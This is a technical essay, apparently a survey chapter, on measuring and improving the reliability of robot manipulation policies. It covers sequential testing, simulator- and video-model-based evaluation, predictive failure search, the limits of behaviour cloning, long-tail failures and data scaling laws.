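The Toyota study used blind, randomised testing to deal with both drift and biased scorers. For each starting arrangement, the robot ran every policy once, in random order, before moving on to the next arrangement, so any change in lighting or wear affected all the policies about equally. The evaluator didn't know which policy was running, and put the objects back by matching the live camera view to a reference image laid over it. *The Gaussian Is Enough* (2026), a comparison of training methods, used almost the same procedure on a two-armed robot.

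Blinding doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The Toyota study used 1,800 on real robots, with 50 for each policy on each task and condition. The success rates of Toyota's pretrained policy and one trained from scratch were statistically distinguishable on only two of five complex new tasks, though scores for partial progress separated the policies on four. To compare policies, the researchers had chosen hard tasks, aiming for success rates of around 50 percent. Even a perfect score in 50 trials would not rule out a failure rate of 5.8 percent.

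Sequential tests save trials by letting an evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary significance test shouldn't be used this way, because an evaluator who checks after every trial and stops when the result looks good will too often declare a winner between two equal policies. STEP, a test that Snyder and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this by spreading the allowed risk of error across the trials. The evaluator fixes a maximum number of trials and a total risk, say 50 trials and 5 percent. Before the first trial, a program works out which tallies of successes would justify stopping after each trial, allowing another 0.1 percentage points of risk each time.

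STEP needs few trials when one policy is much better than the other. On a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56 and 92 percent of 50 trials, and the first 19 trials of each were enough for STEP to tell them apart. Across the paper's experiments, it needed up to 32 percent fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. Policies with closer success rates are harder to compare. OpenVLA put a carrot on a plate in 76 percent of trials and another policy, Octo, in 68 percent, but 100 trials of each were too few for STEP to determine which was better. The researchers estimate that a confident answer would take about 500.

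A newer test, N-SCORE, gives partial credit for episodes that get some of the way. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, score each episode from 0 to 1, for example by the share of subtasks completed. The test starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the new and old policies' scores and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends only on earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent. So the evaluator can stop and declare the new policy better as soon as it reaches 20. On five of Toyota's real-robot tasks, with 500 trials planned, STEP would have used 376 and N-SCORE 286.

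Partial credit will probably help less as policies get better, because a nearly perfect policy gets the full score on almost every trial. If a policy that succeeds 98 percent of the time is compared with one that succeeds 99 percent of the time in paired trials, both succeed or both fail in about 97 of every 100 pairs, and counting successes in those pairs doesn't show which policy is better.

Stopping early also can't reduce the number of trials needed to show a very low failure rate. If a test approves a policy after 1,000 clean trials, it will approve one that fails once in a thousand at least 37 percent of the time, since $0.999^{1000} = 0.37$. Keeping that risk to 5 percent takes at least 2,995 trials under any stopping rule. Early stopping is useful for rejecting bad policies, since one that succeeds 95 percent of the time will take 20 trials on average to reach its first failure. But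 all of these guarantees depend on independent trials, so no stopping rule can make up for testing with only one batch of parts.

### Adding simulated trials

A simulator can run thousands of episodes overnight, but its success rate may differ from the real one. SureSim, a method from Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, uses a small number of real trials to correct the difference. Each real trial has a simulated twin with the same object in the same place. In its simplest form, the estimate is

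$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i).$$

The first term is the average score over $N$ extra simulated trials, and the second is the average gap between the real score $Y_i$ and the simulated score $f_i$ over $n$ pairs. If the simulated scores are 10 points too high, the second term subtracts those 10 points.

Badithela and colleagues tested whether a policy that had learned to pick up a tomato could pick up other objects. They used 60 objects in both reality and simulation, and 700 more in simulation only. Adding the simulation results narrowed the 90 percent confidence interval on the policy's average score from 18.7 to 16 points. Getting the same precision without the simulator would have taken about a third more real trials. With a second policy, π0, the reduction in real trials was slightly smaller. These gains are modest given the work of building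 a matching simulator.

The saving depends on whether the simulator can predict which real trials will go badly. For the tomato policy, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. But when the researchers tested π0 only from the three starting positions where it did better, the correlation dropped to about zero and the saving disappeared. This problem may be common at high reliability, where the few remaining failures can come from details the simulator leaves out.

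More simulated trials can't make up for a shortage of real ones either. If a simulator matched the real outcome in all 60 pairs, it could still be wrong in up to 4.9 percent of cases, by the same formula as before. Showing that it is wrong less than once in a thousand takes 2,995 real trials, which would be enough to test the policy directly.

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of work, so several groups now use video models instead. Such a model takes a starting image and the robot's actions and generates the camera images that would follow. These models have become good at ranking policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared predicted and real success rates for six policies over 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, but it used only 20 real trials per policy, so much of the disagreement could be noise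 in the real results.

Predicted success rates can correlate highly with real ones and still be wrong. A simulator that halved every policy's success rate would have a perfect correlation. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) likewise finds the predictions useful for ranking policies, even though they don't always match real success rates.

*PrimeSim* (2026) ranked eight policies in the same order as a physics simulator, and its predicted success rates were off by 2.8 points on average. That accuracy works well for choosing between policies that succeed 79 and 85 percent of the time, but 2.8 points is 28 times the failure rate of a 99.9 percent policy. Wan2.2, the video model that *PrimeSim* used for comparison, underestimated the success rates of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points.

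Video models can also make a policy look more reliable than it is. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models often showed a failed grasp as a success, and its training method cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both models tested tended to make tasks easier than they were on the real robot. Predicting the outcome of a single episode is even harder. The best simulator in *WorldLine* (2026) correctly predicted success or failure 74 percent of the time. Always guessing "success" for a policy that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time would be right far more often, but it would miss every failure.

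### Looking for failures on purpose

Random trials find rare failures slowly, so it makes sense to look where failures are likely. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a program that does this without moving the robot. An image generator edits photographs from the robot's cameras, for example by making the lighting blue or adding a person beside the table. RoboART then measures how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold. It sets the threshold so that, under normal conditions, the share of flagged images matches the policy's known failure rate. The share flagged after an edit is then the predicted failure rate under the new condition.

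Majumdar and colleagues checked RoboART's predictions for two grasping policies under twelve changed conditions, in more than 500 real trials. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The predictions are therefore too coarse to measure reliability, but good enough to find serious weaknesses. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65 percent to about 10, while a person standing nearby made little difference. RoboART correctly predicted that the table's height would matter much more than the person. It can't find problems that the cameras don't show, such as an object that looks the same but weighs more.

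A search like this can disprove a claim of 99.9 percent with few trials. If the table is at the wrong height in 1 percent of episodes and the policy then fails 90 percent of the time, that problem alone causes failures in 0.9 percent of all episodes, so the overall success rate can't be above 99.1 percent. Twenty trials at the wrong height would expose the problem, whereas random testing would need about 2,000 episodes to include that many. But a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the policy is reliable, because nobody knows what share of the possible failures it covered.

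### Fixed stations and open-ended settings

Certifying 99.9 percent reliability is practical at a fixed workstation. A station that runs 2,000 cycles a day completes the required 2,995 in a day and a half, so production itself can serve as the test, provided that the policy stays frozen and someone other than the robot records the failures. Spreading the cycles over several weeks would cover more batches, shifts and lighting conditions. AgiBot's livestream was long enough at 17,625 units, but its count can't certify reliability without a definition of success.

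Reliability is much harder to show in homes and other open-ended settings, because the policy has to work in places where nobody has tested it. Suppose a policy passed in all 140 of the environments planned for RoboColosseum, and that these were a random sample of the places where people will use it. It could still fail in up to 2.1 percent of all such places. To show that it fails in fewer than one place in a thousand, it would have to pass in 2,995 places, with enough trials in each to notice a problem. Simulation and failure search can suggest which places to try first, but neither can show how often situations that the testers left out will occur in the real world. An update to the policy can also introduce new failures, so strictly speaking, the count starts again from zero after each update.

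## Why does imitating people stop short of full reliability?

Behaviour cloning treats robot control as a prediction problem, but in most prediction problems, such as labelling photographs, a mistake doesn't affect the next input. If a robot moves its gripper a centimetre too far, however, its next image may show a situation that never came up in the demonstrations, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

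### How much compounding error can cost

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that this effect, compounding error, can make the cost of imitation grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0, if all is well, and 1. In the states that the demonstrator visits, the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ per step. Until its first mistake, the policy stays in those states, so the chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case the robot never gets back on track and pays the full cost for all $T-t+1$ remaining steps. The expected extra cost is then at most

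$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $T = 500$, which is ten seconds of motion at 50 commands a second, $\varepsilon T^2$ is 25.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) proved an upper bound on the extra cost that can be much smaller, for a policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself. In their proof, the demonstrator controls every step at first, and the policy then takes over one step at a time. Each additional step under the policy changes the outcome only if the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and adds at most $u$ to the cost. Over $T$ steps, the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$. If $u$ is 1, the bound is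 0.05 instead of 25.

The size of $u$ depends on whether the demonstrator could repair the mistake by taking over immediately afterwards. If the robot has nudged a cup, the demonstrator can nudge it back, so $u$ is small. If it has dropped a glass, nobody can undo the mistake, so $u$ may be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. A low error rate in the states the policy reaches also requires training data from those states. DAgger, the 2011 paper's method, collects this data by asking the demonstrator what to do in them.

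The 25 and the 0.05 are counts of bad steps, not failed episodes. Suppose we score only whether an episode fails, and the demonstrator always succeeds. Then an episode can fail only if the policy makes at least one mistake, which has a probability of at most $\varepsilon T$, or 5 percent. So a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps is about 95 percent reliable over 500 steps, even if every mistake causes a failure. To reach 99.9 percent, it would have to err about fifty times less often or recover from roughly 49 of every 50 mistakes.

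### When the quadratic penalty disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that behavior cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty under certain assumptions. They looked at the chance that the policy and the demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode, which is the same whichever of them is in control, because both pass through the same states until they first disagree. Moving from the demonstrator's states to the policy's therefore adds no extra penalty.

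If training maximises the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's actions, the chance that the two disagree is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, however long the task is. The bound on the total points lost then grows linearly with the task length $T$ if the policy can lose a point at every step, and doesn't grow with $T$ if the episode is only marked as a pass or a fail. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer episodes didn't make imitation worse.

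The proof assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, that some setting of the network would reproduce the demonstrator exactly, and that the same network controls every step. Robot policies usually do use the same network at every step, but people don't always do the same thing in the same state. The demonstrators in those tests were trained programs rather than people. Foster and colleagues proved that when a demonstrator's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

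A more basic problem with applying these bounds to robots is that both the old one and the new one require the policy to match the demonstrator exactly most of the time, as *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) points out. A program choosing between "left" and "right" can do that. A policy that outputs a position in millimetres will almost always be off by some fraction, so strictly speaking it errs at every step and $\varepsilon$ is 1. The bounds then allow the policy to fail completely, so they give no useful guarantee of reliability.

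For continuous actions, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that small errors can grow exponentially. A one-dimensional example shows why. Let $x$ be the robot's distance from the demonstrated path, and suppose that

$$x_{t+1} = \pm\rho\,x_t + u_t, \qquad \rho > 1,$$

where $u_t$ is the policy's correction and the sign is a fixed property of the robot. The demonstrator knows the sign and keeps $x$ at zero, so the recordings contain no evidence of it. If the policy responds with $u_t = kx_t$, each step multiplies the deviation by $k+\rho$ or $k-\rho$, depending on the sign. At least one of these is as large as $\rho$ in size, whatever $k$ is. The policy has to guess which way to correct, and a wrong guess makes the deviation grow.

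In the paper's full example, the robot would drift back to the path if the policy did nothing. Even so, the error can grow by 5 percent per step, which makes it about 130 times larger after 100 steps. In the researchers' simulation, random actions did better than every learned policy. A cloned policy also got worse at the task during training while its prediction error on new demonstrations fell, so a falling prediction error doesn't guarantee a more reliable robot.

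This worst case applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with any randomness the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues found that predicting actions in chunks avoids the exponential growth in their example, and that diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, at least reduce the error. Plain behaviour cloning also avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the robot's physics may be unstable, they prove that no method can rule out exponential growth using ordinary demonstrations alone.

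### Action chunks and noisy demonstrations

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, worked out when chunks are enough. The physical system has to be stable without feedback: if the robot starts from two slightly different positions and receives the same commands, the gap between the two runs must shrink exponentially. Many arms come close to this in free space because the policy outputs a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. During a chunk, the policy can't overreact to its own deviation, so the deviation has time to fade. With long enough chunks, the policy's error in use stays within a constant multiple of its training error, however long the task. (The proof also assumes that the policy would be stable on some model of the robot, which ordinary training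 doesn't guarantee.)

On Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action helped much less. But on a simulated running robot without a stabilising controller, using chunks made performance much worse.

For such systems, Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random errors to the commands the robot executes in some of the demonstrations, while recording the commands the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how to correct a deviation. If the physics are smooth enough, the bound on the policy's error grows only in proportion to the task's length. In simulation, the method worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the demonstrator for help. It is less clear that it suits fine manipulation, because contact between a gripper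 and a part is abrupt rather than smooth, and the researchers caution that random disturbances may be undesirable in highly dexterous work.

Chunks do help a great deal in practice, but perhaps for other reasons. Lazzati and colleagues compared three ways of choosing actions in simulation:

| Tasks | One action from the current image | Action chunks | One action from an older image |
|---|---|---|---|
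| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-Object | 59.8% | 98.0% | 97.4% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

The policy in the last column decides afresh at every step, and on the Libero tasks it does about as well as chunks or better. This is evidence against the common explanation that chunks help by leaving the policy with fewer decisions and so fewer chances to err. Lazzati and colleagues think that an older image helps because it dates from before the latest errors, so it looks more like the training data. On Tool Hang, that accounts for only half of the gain. They attribute most of the rest to averaging, in which a policy trained on chunks learns to predict the same action from images of many different ages and becomes more robust by using all of those predictions.

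With action chunking, between 2 and 25 percent of episodes in this table still fail. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Goyal added errors of about the size a trained policy makes at many points in 12 simulated manipulation tasks, then measured how the deviation changed over the next 24 steps. It clearly shrank in fewer than 6 percent of states and clearly grew in 3 to 31 percent. In the remaining states, it mostly changed by less than a factor of two. Most of the growth came in the first few steps, after which it levelled off.

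These results are less alarming than exponential growth would be, but they don't fit the assumption that errors fade by themselves. Choosing a new action at every step often stopped an error from growing but rarely made it shrink. Goyal worked alone and only in simulation, so the percentages may not carry over to real robots. Still, an error that persists is enough to ruin an insertion with a millimetre of clearance.

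### Demonstrations of success

Developers usually train on demonstrations that succeeded. For example, MimicGen, a tool that generates new demonstrations by adapting human ones, discards any that fail. This avoids teaching the robot to copy failures, but it also leaves the policy with no information about the consequences of failure. The training objective penalises a two-millimetre error in open space as heavily as the same error at the edge of a hole, although the first is harmless and the second may jam the part.

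Two policies can predict a demonstrator's actions equally well and still differ widely in reliability. On several of the Libero tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found almost the same prediction error with and without action chunking, but a much higher success rate with it.

Excessive force is a particularly difficult problem for imitation. Humanoid doesn't want its policies to copy demonstrations in which the robot pushes too hard, but recordings that contain only gentle contact don't show which movements lead to hard contact. The company argues that imitation can at best teach a policy to respond to force once it occurs, not to prevent it.

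The recordings also contain few recoveries, because a good demonstrator seldom needs one. A robot trained on a thousand correct grasps of a shirt has no example of what to do when the shirt has slid half off the table. Cleaner demonstrations may contain even fewer recoveries.

Human demonstrators sometimes make mistakes, and a recording in which someone drops a sleeve and picks it up again is still a successful episode, so a policy can learn recovery from it. The warehouse company Ultra credits π0.6 with finding its own ways to recover, so a policy trained by imitation on a large, untidy dataset can evidently recover from some mistakes. But imitation probably doesn't teach a policy to recover from the mistakes it typically makes, because people and policies err differently. An operator may never produce the half-closed grasp that a policy produces once an hour.

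### Causal confusion

A policy can also learn to act on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). Behaviour cloning rewards a policy for using any cue that predicts the demonstrator's action, whether or not the cue caused the action.

Suppose an operator records demonstrations for a robot that picks metal rings out of a bin, each time lowering the gripper until a ring lies between the fingers and then closing it. The bin was full in every recording, so the gripper always closed about 20 centimetres above the table. A policy trained on these recordings receives both the camera image and the arm's position. The position is much easier to read than a cluttered image of shiny metal, so the policy may learn to close the gripper at 20 centimetres. That works on a full bin, but as the bin empties, the gripper starts to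 close on air.

Testing the policy on held-out demonstrations wouldn't expose the mistake, because the bin was full in those too. Another 10,000 recordings of full bins wouldn't correct it either, but a modest number with half-empty bins might. De Haan and colleagues also found that giving a policy more information can make it perform worse, since each extra input may contain another misleading cue. In this example, hiding the arm's position would force the policy to look for the ring.

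Humanoid expects reinforcement learning to remove such errors, because a policy that relies on the wrong cue eventually fails, and training then discourages the behaviour. This works only if the cue becomes misleading during practice. If someone refills the bin every hour, the robot can practise for weeks without ever closing its gripper on nothing.

### What the demonstrator knows and the policy doesn't

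Sometimes the policy's input lacks information the operator used. An operator remembers what happened a minute ago and may see the scene from a different angle. Suppose a robot has to put one spoonful of sugar into a cup of black coffee. The sugar dissolves, so the cup looks the same before and after. A policy that receives only the current image can learn how often the operator added sugar when the cup looked like this, but it can't tell whether this cup already has some. More demonstrations would only make its estimate of that frequency more accurate.

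Lazzati and colleagues found a real example in a simulated drawer-opening task. After reaching the handle, the demonstrators paused for several steps, perhaps to make sure of the grip, and then pulled. Nothing in the image changed during the pause, so a policy that acts on the current image alone learns to either wait or pull, each with some probability. It can therefore pull too early and end up in a state that wasn't in its training data. A chunk that covers the whole pause solves this, but it wouldn't help with the sugar if the spoonful went in a minute earlier.

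Lazzati and colleagues report that policies conditioned on their full history typically perform very poorly, even though giving the policy a memory seems the obvious remedy. They suspect that a limited set of demonstrations can't cover enough of the possible histories. Causal confusion may also contribute, since the robot's last movement predicts its next one very well but isn't the reason for it.

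The most disputed missing input is touch. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in the essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch. People with numbed fingertips, for example, fumble with a match they can see clearly. Brooks thinks companies that train humanoids on videos of people at work are collecting the wrong data, because video doesn't record what the hands feel.

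Groups that rely on cameras have mostly responded with results. Amin and colleagues' robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. Humanoid's policies, which the company describes as vision-based, reached 98 and 99 percent success on two production tasks after reinforcement learning. Remote-control demonstrations also support the case for cameras. On many rigs, the operator feels little or nothing of what the gripper touches but still completes the task, so vision must have been enough for that task.

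These results show that robots can do a lot of useful work without a sense of touch. Humanoid's handover policy succeeded 80 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 98 percent afterwards, and the company reports no new sensors, so missing touch can't explain most of the failures left by imitation. It could still explain many of the remaining 2 percent, and the argument from remote control doesn't apply to tasks that operators can't do without touch. Even Humanoid measures force at the wrist, where a separate safeguard stops the arm and pulls it back if the force is too high. Brooks is probably wrong if he means that camera-based robots can't be useful, but he may well be right about fine assembly at 99.9 percent reliability. A fair test would train the same policy with and without touch sensors and compare the two on a task where few failures remain.

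### The demonstrator's own limits

Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would have the demonstrator's faults. Amin and colleagues say that a policy trained only by imitation can perform at best as well as the demonstrations in its data. People who steer a robot remotely are often slower and clumsier than people working with their own hands, so this limit can be well below ordinary human performance.

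Speed is hard to add after the demonstrations are recorded. Humanoid explains that if a robot plays its learned motions faster, the gripper can still close only so fast, so the arm starts to pull away before the fingers have closed. The company also tried speeding up the policy during training, which helped up to a point but failed beyond that. Reinforcement learning raised throughput by 42 percent on one of the company's tasks and more than doubled it on another, which suggests that the robots were capable of much higher throughput than their demonstrators achieved with them.

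The ceiling on reliability is less strict, because developers can discard bad recordings. Suppose an operator drops one item in fifty. If the drops come from an occasional loose grip, deleting those episodes leaves only firm grips, and the policy may become more reliable than the operator. But filtering doesn't help if the operator always uses the same grip and it slips one time in fifty. The remaining recordings all show that grip, so a policy that copies it will also drop one item in fifty.

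### What more demonstrations can fix

More recordings of the same kind should reduce compounding error by making the policy's individual mistakes rarer. But reliability improves slowly this way. In the 500-step example, mistakes would have to become fifty times rarer to raise reliability from 95 to 99.9 percent. More recordings also do little to reduce causal confusion, and they don't compensate for a missing sensor or correct an operator's risky habit.

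Different kinds of demonstrations can help much more than additional clean successes, so a team with a fixed budget would probably do better to spend it on them. Demonstrations that start from a bad grasp teach recovery, those with disturbances teach correction, and those with half-empty bins remove the correlation between height and grasping. A policy that lacks necessary information needs a sensor, a memory or a redesigned task. To exceed the demonstrator's speed, or to learn how serious a failure is, the policy needs data from its own attempts. Even the best-planned demonstrations cover only the mistakes and conditions that someone thought to stage or happened to record.

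## Why do rare situations dominate the remaining failures?

A large set of demonstrations can still leave out most of the situations that make a robot fail. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 episodes, the chance that 1,000 demonstrations include it is $1-(1-0.0001)^{1000}$, or 9.5 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 demonstrations. At a station that runs 2,000 cycles a day, one such situation hardly matters, since it causes a failure every five days. But there may be hundreds of these situations, forming a long tail in which each is rare but together they are common.

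### A model of the long tail

Suppose a policy succeeds in 95 percent of episodes and fails only in 203 situations. Three common situations each come up once in 100 episodes, and the other 200 each come up once in 10,000. The common situations cause failures in 3 percent of episodes and the rare ones in 2 percent.

| Situations repaired | Success rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 100 |
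| 3 common | 98% | 40 |
| 3 common, 100 rare | 99% | 20 |
| 3 common, 190 rare | 99.9% | 2 |

The first three repairs add 3 percentage points, and the next 190 add 1.9. A team that fixes its most frequent failures first will therefore progress quickly and then plateau, even if it works just as hard throughout.

Developers also need longer to prepare a fix for a rare failure. If a fix requires 20 examples of the situation, the station produces them in one day for a common situation and in 100 days for a rare one.

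Real frequencies probably don't fall into two neat groups. Suppose instead that 1,000 situations follow Zipf's law, so the second most common occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Halving the failure rate then takes 24 repairs, but cutting it tenfold takes about 470.

### Rare cases in real logs

Most published failure logs are too short to include many rare failures, but some contain a few. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), a general vision-language model controlled a robot through 800 benchmark episodes and failed in 63. Of those failures, 23 came from tasks in which the robot had to push a cube the way it had been shown, and each time the model marked the task complete with the gripper still closed. Correcting that one error might raise the success rate from 92 to 95 percent. Three other kinds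 of failure occurred only once each. In one of them, a container stayed caught between the robot's fingers after a long movement.

Longer runs turn up stranger cases. Amin and colleagues had to deal with flattened boxes that stuck together or bent when the robot tried to assemble them. *GEN-1* (2026), a report on a robot model by the American start-up Generalist, describes a washer bumped so far out of the gripper that the robot no longer held it properly, and large deformable objects that ended up in unexpected shapes. In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (2026), a Lego brick stuck to the robot's fingertips.

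In the Generalist examples, the robot recovered by setting the washer down and grasping it again or using its other hand, and by pulling the brick off with its free hand. The company says the washer recoveries were well outside the training data. These recoveries are the best objection to the model above, which assumes that a policy fails whenever it meets a situation it hasn't learned. Broad training can evidently remove some rare failures before anyone has recorded them. But examples of successful recovery don't show how often recovery fails, which determines how many rare failures remain.

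Repairs can also create new kinds of failure. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compares three systems over 150 trials each. The VLA π0.5 failed 125 times, mostly by going for the wrong object. Pigey, a system that plans each step and checks the result, failed four times. Two of those failures were bad grasps, and in the other two the checker reported success when the robot had failed, an error that a system without a checker couldn't have made.

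### Estimating the failures nobody has seen

If many types of failure in a log have occurred exactly once, there are probably many more that haven't occurred yet. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next episode brings a new type of failure is about $f_1/n$, where $f_1$ is the number of types seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of episodes. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts how I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. The paper uses a version that counts only "interesting" items, which suits a robot log because only the failures are of interest.

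To see why it works, let $p_k$ be the frequency of failure type $k$. The chance that it occurs exactly once in $n$ episodes is $n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, so on average

$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \sum_k p_k\,(1-p_k)^{n-1}.$$

Each term is the chance that type $k$ does not occur in the first $n-1$ episodes and then occurs in episode $n$. The sum is therefore the chance that episode $n$ fails in a way not seen before.

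Here is an invented log of 10,000 episodes, or five days at the station:

| Failure (invented data) | Types | Failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Part slips out of the gripper | 1 | 84 |
| Two parts picked up together | 1 | 41 |
| Part set down askew | 1 | 22 |
| Types seen two to five times | 6 | 18 |
| Types seen once | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 24 | 180 |

The success rate is 98.2 percent. The estimated chance of a previously unseen type of failure is 15 in 10,000, or 0.15 percent, which means three such failures a day. Even if the team completely fixed all 24 known types, the policy would succeed about 99.85 percent of the time, which falls short of 99.9 percent.

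This result depends on how the team sorts its failures. If it labels every failure either "bad grasp" or "bad placement", no type occurs only once and the estimate is zero. If it treats every failure as unique, the estimate is 1.8 percent, which equals the whole failure rate. A sensible rule is to count two failures as the same type if the same fix would prevent both.

The estimate is also uncertain. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

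$$\frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For the invented log at 95 percent confidence, the second term is 5 percentage points, so the limit is far above the policy's total failure rate. Shrinking that term to 0.1 points would take about 25 million episodes. A team that needs a guarantee is better off repairing what it can and running a few thousand fresh trials. Good–Turing is more useful as a quick warning that a list of known failures is incomplete.

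Software testers already use this estimate to decide when to stop testing. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing, in which a program receives huge numbers of generated inputs until one exposes a fault. After twelve hours of one test, the estimated chance that the next input would do something new was 7 in a million, and after a day it was below 1 in a million. A robot station would need more than a year and a half of production to get a nonzero estimate that low.

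Seeing a situation once may not be enough for a policy to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing estimate to situations that appear in a dataset fewer than some minimum number of times. By that measure, the gaps in a robot's training data are larger than the plain estimate suggests.

### What a nine costs in data

Many robot companies expect to overcome the long tail by collecting much more data. Whether this can work depends on how fast the failure rate falls as the data grows. If that rate is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the amount of data, cutting it tenfold requires multiplying $N$ by $10^{1/\alpha}$. That is 10 times the data if $\alpha$ is 1, 100 times if it is 0.5, and about 2,150 times if it is 0.3.

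The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the shape of the tail. Suppose the frequency of the $k$-th most common situation is proportional to $k^{-s}$, with $s$ above 1, and that a policy fails only in situations missing from its data. A dataset of $N$ episodes covers roughly the situations more frequent than $1/N$, which are about the first $N^{1/s}$. The combined frequency of the rest falls as $N^{-(1-1/s)}$, so $\alpha$ is $1-1/s$. If $s$ is 2, $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the tail is heavier and $s$ is 1.5, $\alpha$ is one third, and each additional nine of reliability takes 1,000 times as much data.

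Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, made the first careful measurement of such exponents for real robots. They recorded people pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 environments and with up to 32 objects. Then they trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these and tested them only on environments or objects that were new to the policy. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task. The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law:

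| What the training data varied | Pouring water: exponent (data for a tenfold cut) | Placing a mouse: exponent (data for a tenfold cut) |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.70 (27 times) | 0.70 (27 times) |
| Environments | 0.84 (15 times) | 0.47 (140 times) |
| Both together | 0.58 (53 times) | 0.68 (29 times) |

"Data" here means new objects or environments. More recordings of the same ones soon stopped helping. With 16 environments and four objects in each, performance levelled off at about 800 of the more than 6,400 available demonstrations. We would expect this from the long tail, because after many recordings in the same kitchen, another one rarely contains anything new.

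With 32 environments, each with its own object, the policies succeeded 85 to 92.5 percent of the time on four tasks. Lin and colleagues predict that scoring 0.99 on placing the mouse would take 1,191 environment-object pairs, 37 times as many as they collected. By the same formula, 0.999 would take about 35,000. I wouldn't put much weight on either number, since each curve has only six points. They also left out a constant for errors that more data can't remove, because six points were too few to estimate it. If such errors affected 1 percent of episodes, the curve would flatten at 99 percent no matter how many environments the team added.

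### The larger datasets of 2025 and 2026

Later datasets are thousands of times larger, but most of their scaling laws describe prediction error rather than failures. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) uses 270,000 hours of manipulation data and fits a power law to the error in predicting the next action. *HumanScale* (2026) and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) also measure prediction error, with up to 5,000 and 20,000 hours of data, respectively.

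It isn't clear how well prediction error indicates reliability. *EgoScale* (2026), which used more than 20,000 hours of human video, found that prediction error correlates strongly with performance on real robots, while Lin and colleagues found that it often doesn't. Both findings can be true, because a measure may distinguish bad policies from decent ones but not a policy that succeeds 99 percent of the time from one that succeeds 99.9 percent of the time.

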